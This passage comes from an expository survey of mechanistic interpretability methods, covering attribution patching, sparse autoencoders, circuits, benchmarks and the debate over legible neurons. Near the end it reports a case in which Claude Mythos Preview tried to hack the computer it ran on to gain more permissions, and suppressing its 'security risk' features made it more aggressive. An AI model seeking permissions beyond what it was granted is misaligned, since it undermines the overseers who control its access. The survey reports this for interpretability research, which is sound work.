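| B | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both networks have the input gradient (1, 0), so no method that uses only this gradient and the input can tell them apart. The contributions of the hidden units differ between the networks, and they equal the relevance that LRP gave these units. The unit x₁ − x₂ has the same activation in both networks but contributes twice as much in B. Removing it confirms this: the output falls to 2.5 in A and to 2 in B. The gradient with respect to the hidden units predicts these results exactly, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units as long as A's outer ReLU stays active.

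A different second input can change the result completely. With (2, 3) instead of (0, 0), the unit x₁ − x₂ in A falls from 1 to 0, x₂ − x₁ rises from 0 to 1, and x₁ + x₂ stays at 5. The effects are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The sum unit had by far the largest contribution with (0, 0), but it has no effect here because the two inputs have the same sum.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a common test for language models, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model chooses Mary over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

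### Where the approximation fails

Like the input gradient, attribution patching fails when a function is saturated. Kramár and colleagues found this in attention layers. If a patch changes only one key, the softmax that computes the attention weight reduces to a sigmoid function. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and its derivative is 0.0025. If the patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

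They also found that the estimate can be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an effect of −9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To catch such cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When they block the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

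Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP\*. They focused on components that attribution patching misses, because researchers can patch the highest-scoring components exactly and discard any that don't matter. On language models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other fast methods they tried, and the repairs reduced the number it missed. Blocking layers requires an extra backward pass per layer, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

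Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error more generally. For an activation that is a single number and changes by δ, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

effect ≈ δM′(a) + ½δ²M″(a)

If M = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 0, the true effect is −9. The gradient alone gives −3 × 6 = −18, and the second term adds ½ × 9 × 2 = 9, which corrects the estimate exactly. For activations with many coordinates, this term can be computed with one more backward pass. They found that the error comes mainly from the later layers and almost not at all from the curvature of the component's own activation function. They therefore argue that repairs such as AtP\*, which address only the nonlinearity at the component, are incomplete.

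When an activation changes a lot, they divide the change into steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and in the "facts" task it recalls facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
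|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Backward passes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The one-step correction worked well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that it overshot and doubled the error. For facts, even the best methods were off by about 40%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

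Such errors can change which components an explanation includes. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked seventh in importance by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. The correction relies on smooth nonlinear functions, which most current language models use. A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink, so its second derivative is zero there and the extra term adds nothing.

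Improvements that take less computation may be possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies patches to a model's whole internal state, reports that gradients taken halfway between the two activations gave estimates closer to the true effect than gradients at the starting point in most of the places it tested. In the example with a², the halfway gradient is 3, which gives the correct effect of −9. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2 and that the errors tended to be in the same direction. Its method patches a few components exactly and uses the results to correct the other estimates.

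### From components to circuits

A mechanistic explanation must also show how the important components work together, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

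To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it, for example with values from the second input, and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing kept)) / (M(whole network) − M(nothing kept))

A value of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. At (3, 2) with a baseline of zeros, the unit x₁ + x₂ alone gives A an output of 2.5 out of 3, a faithfulness of 0.83. In B, the unit x₂ alone gives an output of 2 out of 3, a faithfulness of 0.67.

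Scores for single connections can be quite inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections matched the exact effects only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average over five points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does for input features. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching. The difference was large on subject-verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the essential connection from the input to the first MLP.

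Integrated gradients seems to have helped by ranking the few most important connections better, although it did not consistently estimate the effects of individual connections more accurately. On the names task, both methods reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6 when they scored connections by the difference between the two names' logits, while exact patching exceeded 0.8.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

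Even a faithful circuit is hard to understand if nobody can tell what its parts represent, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

For example, two internal coordinates can represent three concepts with the directions

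(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate is nonzero for every concept, so its value alone cannot identify a concept. But if only one concept is present at a time, the two coordinates together identify it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on the activations x of the network under study:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

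x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The hidden layer h is larger than x, and each of its units is a learned internal feature. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping h mostly zero, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above, with no biases, and the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying it by each direction gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into (0, 1, 0). Only the internal feature for the second concept is active, and it reconstructs the activation perfectly. If the first two concepts are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and h is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The features for both concepts are active, but they reconstruct only half of the activation. Larger networks have room for many more directions with less overlap, but reconstruction errors remain.

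Barez and colleagues note that the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding. Cirillo and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may not learn the concept a researcher is looking for.

### A circuit from subject to verb

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from such internal features. They trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and rewrote each activation as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error. They treated each feature and each error as a component, estimated the components' effects with integrated gradients at ten points, and kept the components whose effects exceeded a threshold. They scored the connections between components in a similar way.

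One example is the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be "does", not "do", because the subject is the singular "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer. To find the parts of the network responsible for choosing the verb, the researchers compared this sentence with one that begins "The athletes".

In the circuit, some internal features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. These features promote matching verb forms directly, and they also act through a second route. In that route, features that detect the start of the clause "that the managers like" help move the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Further features then promote singular or plural verbs. The model handles sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" in much the same way.

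An input attribution could at best show that "athlete" mattered. This circuit also offers an account of how the information gets past "managers". But the account covers only part of what the model does. The circuit's 86 components had a faithfulness of only 0.21, because Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to limit how many components they had to label.

On average across four types of sentence, circuits of learned features recovered most of the behaviour with fewer than 100 components, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned features, because their circuits also contained reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. Removing these errors from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance.

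Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A human reviewer then read the descriptions of the internal features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The match with profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Unlike TCAV, this approach does not require anyone to suspect the cue in advance.

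### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations at one place in the network, but it does not describe how an MLP turns its input into its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) therefore uses cross-layer transcoders. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), these replace the MLPs and perform their function with more interpretable internal features. The result is a replacement model that imitates the original.

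Researchers can hold the remaining nonlinear steps fixed at the values they had for a given prompt. Each internal feature then affects later ones linearly, and researchers can show the strength of every connection in an attribution graph.

Networks A and B need no replacement, because a ReLU network is already linear once it is clear which units are active. At (3, 2), multiplying the strengths along each path from an input to the output gives these contributions:

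| Path | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ through the unit x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₁ through the other active unit | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₂ through the unit x₁ − x₂ | −1 | −2 |
| x₂ through the other active unit | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Adding up the paths for each input gives (3, 0) for both networks, the same result as gradient times input. The zero for the second input is the sum of two opposite effects, which are twice as strong in B.

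Attribution graphs can reveal intermediate steps in a language model's computation. One well-known test asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the model would have to get to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues studied this task with attribution graphs in 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports analogous results in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct without learned features. The team found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

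Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the wrong neurons. An MLP has a wide hidden layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The next step mixes these neurons into a shorter output, and earlier studies treated the coordinates of that output as neurons. On the verb agreement tasks, the hidden-layer neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the output coordinates did, which casts doubt on the need for learned features.

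Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants, as Ali and colleagues did, and halves the gradient where the network multiplies two activations, which matches AttnLRP's rule for products. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the calculation needed one backward pass instead of ten. However, small circuits are not necessarily easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues found that people rated learned features as clearly more interpretable than neurons, although their study used the neurons that Arora and colleagues consider a poor choice.

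### Comparing circuit-finding methods

Most of these studies used their own tasks and measures. To make methods comparable, Mueller and colleagues created MIB, a benchmark with four tasks and test data that participants cannot see. It measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the connections. The main score is the area between the faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1, so a lower score is better.

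Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark later that year. The last two rows of the table are entries from it:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
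| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Gradient methods do well here, and integrated gradients over inputs was the best of the original methods on average. Exact patching often did worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, and the results may not predict the effect of removing many together. For instance, if an output equals the larger of two equal activations, it changes only when both are removed.

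The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method identified the circuit's connections with an AUROC of 0.81. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes the combined method in the table, which averages three versions of edge attribution patching with a method that learns which connections to remove. The method in the last row drops connections whose effects are positive in some samples and negative in others. It did not do better in every case, scoring 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, which is worse than the 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

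On a second measure, which is higher for circuits that perform better, the combined method raised the score for names in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. A score above 1 means that the circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. Such circuits do the task well but leave out components that work against the right answer, so they don't describe the model accurately.

Another part of MIB tests whether methods can find where a model represents a specific variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list of choices. Researchers copy the supposed representation from one question to another and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. In Llama 3.1, on grade-school science questions, it did so on average 74% of the time for directions learned using the variable, 69% for selected neurons and 55% for selected sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoder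 features again had no advantage over neurons.

### The Jacobian lens

Derivatives can also help researchers interpret an activation directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make the model produce.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix W_U to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this last step to the residual stream of an earlier layer. It works poorly in early layers because the same numbers can represent different things there than in the last layer.

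The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the terms of the final layer. The translation for layer ℓ is a table of average derivatives:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. The scores of the words are then

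softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm stands for the model's usual normalization.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction in the residual stream raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in every prompt, the average effect is 2. If it raises the logit by 4 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 4 in the others, the average is 0 and "spider" does not appear in the list. The product J_ℓ h_ℓ resembles gradient times input, except that the gradient is averaged over other prompts. The resulting words describe what an activation usually does, and only an intervention can confirm that it had the same effect in a particular prompt.

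When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, gives a similar example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the open model Qwen answers correctly without writing down the intermediate step, "spider".

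When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. This suggests that the lens picks up something the model uses, at least for some tasks.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. They also compare the representations it finds to a "global workspace", a concept from a theory of how information becomes available for conscious reasoning in the brain. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations of such results.

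## How well mechanistic explanations stand up to tests

A label such as "legal terminology" on an internal feature can convince people as easily as a heatmap can, but the same method might produce equally readable labels for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have therefore begun to test sparse autoencoders and circuits the way Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones.

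### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

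The test covered 100 internal features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after reading text that activates it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing would score 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random scores differed more on the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random models about as well as those of the trained ones.

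A likely reason is that a random network still gives the word "blue" the same embedding each time. Its layers scramble the embedding without erasing it, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever "blue" appears, and "the word blue" is a correct description of that direction. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. So the autoencoders found different things in the two kinds of model, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

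Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions present at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one matched 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

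The wrong directions can still reconstruct an activation well because it can be split up in more than one way. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also 1.41 times (0.71, 0.71). If the network represents two concepts here, the second version is wrong, yet the sparsity penalty is lower for it because it uses only one internal feature.

They then trained autoencoders on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values:

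| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned a good deal. One kind had fixed random directions but learned when to activate each one, and another could turn its directions by up to about 37 degrees. Even so, if an autoencoder with mostly random directions does nearly as well on the four measures, a good score is hardly proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

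### Many explanations for one behaviour

Comparing a trained network with random ones does not help to choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it, and circuits are often not identifiable in this sense.

Suppose three identical hidden units detect stripes, and each has the value 1 when stripes are present. The output is

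f = 1 − ReLU(1 − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃))

which levels off at 1. Any circuit that keeps at least one of the units reproduces the output, so there are seven faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest leaves three, and nothing distinguishes them because the units are interchangeable. Removing one unit at a time would even suggest that none of them matters.

The same circuit can also have several interpretations. If network B receives only zeros and ones, its hidden units are never active together:

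| Input | Unit x₁ − x₂ | Unit x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last step could be "add the two units", "check whether at least one is active" or "check whether exactly one is active". All three descriptions give the correct output for every input. To decide between them, a researcher has to force both units to 1, which never happens naturally. The descriptions then predict 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Network B returns 2, so its last step is addition.

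According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even when they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. Random networks had such explanations too.

Large networks may be better or worse in this respect. Their many redundant pathways should multiply the number of faithful circuits. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, separately trained autoencoders may find different individual internal features that occupy the same larger subspace. An explanation might therefore be identifiable at a coarser level even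 if its details are not.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with an untrained version of the language model BERT. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, at the usual significance level of 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these findings, but not false findings where the effect is much larger than chance yet no larger than in a random network. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's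 activations, can produce such effects because even random layers pass on information about the words.

The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers estimate from data and which can be wrong. They would have to state three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

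L(e) = average of D(network's answer, answer according to e)

where D measures the difference between two answers. In the example with network B, all three descriptions have an average error of 0 if the questions are the four ordinary inputs. Adding the question of what happens when both units are 1 changes the averages to 0 for "add", 0.2 for "at least one" and 0.4 for "exactly one". Asking fewer questions can never break such a tie. When a tie remains, researchers should report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method happened to return.

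Researchers should also compare the result with a null model, such as the same network with random weights. Suppose a method finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 in a trained network, and circuits with lower scores in each of 20 randomized copies. The p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. But if the randomized copies typically reach 0.75, most of the circuit's score does not come from training. Researchers can make other null models without retraining the network, by randomizing one block of the network, rotating its activations or shuffling the labels.

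When the paper applied such a comparison to probes, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. For circuits and autoencoders, the proposal is still mostly a plan. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers could see the choice. The proposal is also not meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

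### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

An explanation can also fail because the evidence answers a different question from the one the researchers care about. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

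| Evidence | Experiment | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Predict refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Change the activations and count refusals | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect holds for new attacks |
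| Counterfactual | Take one harmful request that the model answered, and find a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change works for other requests |

Training a sparse autoencoder and describing its features only involves observation, but researchers often report the results in causal language. Circuit discovery involves intervening on the model, and it shows that removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on certain prompts. This does not show that the behaviour has no other source.

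Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone with access to a network can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed, but most interesting counterfactuals are about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activations alters that recognition and nothing else.

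Hu and colleagues further split the causal question into whether a component matters to a behaviour and what the component does. Both hidden units of network B matter under all three descriptions above, so removing either one cannot show how the network combines them. Forcing both to 1 can show this, because the descriptions predict different results. They recommend designing experiments this way, by stating what operation a component performs and deriving a prediction that competing accounts would not make.

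They also warn that the rest of a system reacts to an intervention. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, whereas destroying the region disrupts singing only temporarily. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that the head does little or that later components compensated for its removal.

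### Missing parts and unexpected effects

Most mechanistic explanations leave out much of what a network does. One way to measure how much is to replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer typically made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, a measure of prediction error. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss is harder to reduce when it is already low.

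Even if an explanation correctly identifies where a network represents something, changing that part may not have the expected effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active at the time. Suppressing them, which seemed a promising remedy, made the model more aggressive. The features had apparently helped to restrain it, as part of a computation along the lines of "this is a risk, so don't do it". The autoencoder had correctly shown that they were active during the hacking attempts, but not whether they encouraged or discouraged the hacking.

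Individual neurons can sometimes be used to control a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Steering language models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with methods that require training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

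### The dispute over legible neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too mixed up to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. He claims that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, and that researchers can study them without training a second model to untangle them.

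Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network where Cammarata and others had found some of the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata judged 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. A famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that they share.

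Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs seem to have developed from each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

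The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. His team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

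Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have a recognisable job, and Hilton estimates that people understand 0.01% of a model's workings. These estimates do not directly contradict each other, because a complete list of jobs would still not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations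 with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

The 95% result is weaker evidence because random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the western United States" would probably pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Heap and colleagues also showed that people can get predictive descriptions from networks that have learned nothing. The 73% result is better evidence because it comes from an intervention, although it covers only strong activations.

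Other researchers found mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases: one in Llama 3.1 promotes the name "John" for both the Gospel writer and a password-cracking tool. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented related concepts.

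*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports less favourable results. It used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe neurons and then tested the descriptions on new examples. Accuracy was 0.565 for an ordinary model, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.866 for a model designed to have few active neurons. GPT-4o-mini only read examples and could not experiment, so the low score may be partly due to a weak tool. Cammarata gives a similar explanation for the poor results of earlier studies.

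*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct check of Goodfire's sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Goodfire's figure of 8% also left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, its model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

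These counts make it doubtful that anyone could follow a large model's computation by reading its neurons one by one, even if every label were correct. They do not show whether the labels are correct. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is also unknown whether any of these findings apply to companies' unpublished architectures.

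## Whether explanations should be functional or mechanistic

Researchers who argue about functional explanations use "functional" in at least three senses, and in one of them a functional explanation is a mechanistic one.

### Three senses of "functional"

Montavon and colleagues' 2017 tutorial uses "functional" to describe a model's behaviour as a black box, or which outputs it gives for which inputs. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook use the word for nearly the opposite. When they call for a functional understanding of AI, they want researchers to uncover what the tutorial left out, the "functional organisation" of trained networks, meaning the parts that matter and how those parts work together.

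In psychology, "function" usually means purpose. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld contrast mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and causes, with functional understanding, which concerns goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call explanations by purpose "telic" and give the example that the heart exists to pump blood.

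Network B has a functional explanation in each sense:

| Sense of "functional" | Explanation of network B |
|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | It returns the larger of two non-negative numbers |
| Organisation of parts | One unit computes how far the first number exceeds the second, and the output adds this to the second number |
| Purpose | Someone built it to find the higher of two bids |

All three can be true together, so people who defend different ones do not necessarily disagree. Below, "functional" again refers to input-output behaviour.

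### Mechanisms and levels

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential account of mechanisms. According to the summary in Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce the thing to be explained, and it runs from setup conditions to termination conditions.

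In network B at the input (3, 2), the entities are the two hidden units and their weights. Their activities are subtracting, replacing negative results with zero, and adding. The setup condition is the arrival of the two numbers, and the process ends with the output of 3. This output depends on the organisation as much as on the parts. If the last step subtracted the second unit from the first, the same two units would give 1 − 2 = −1.

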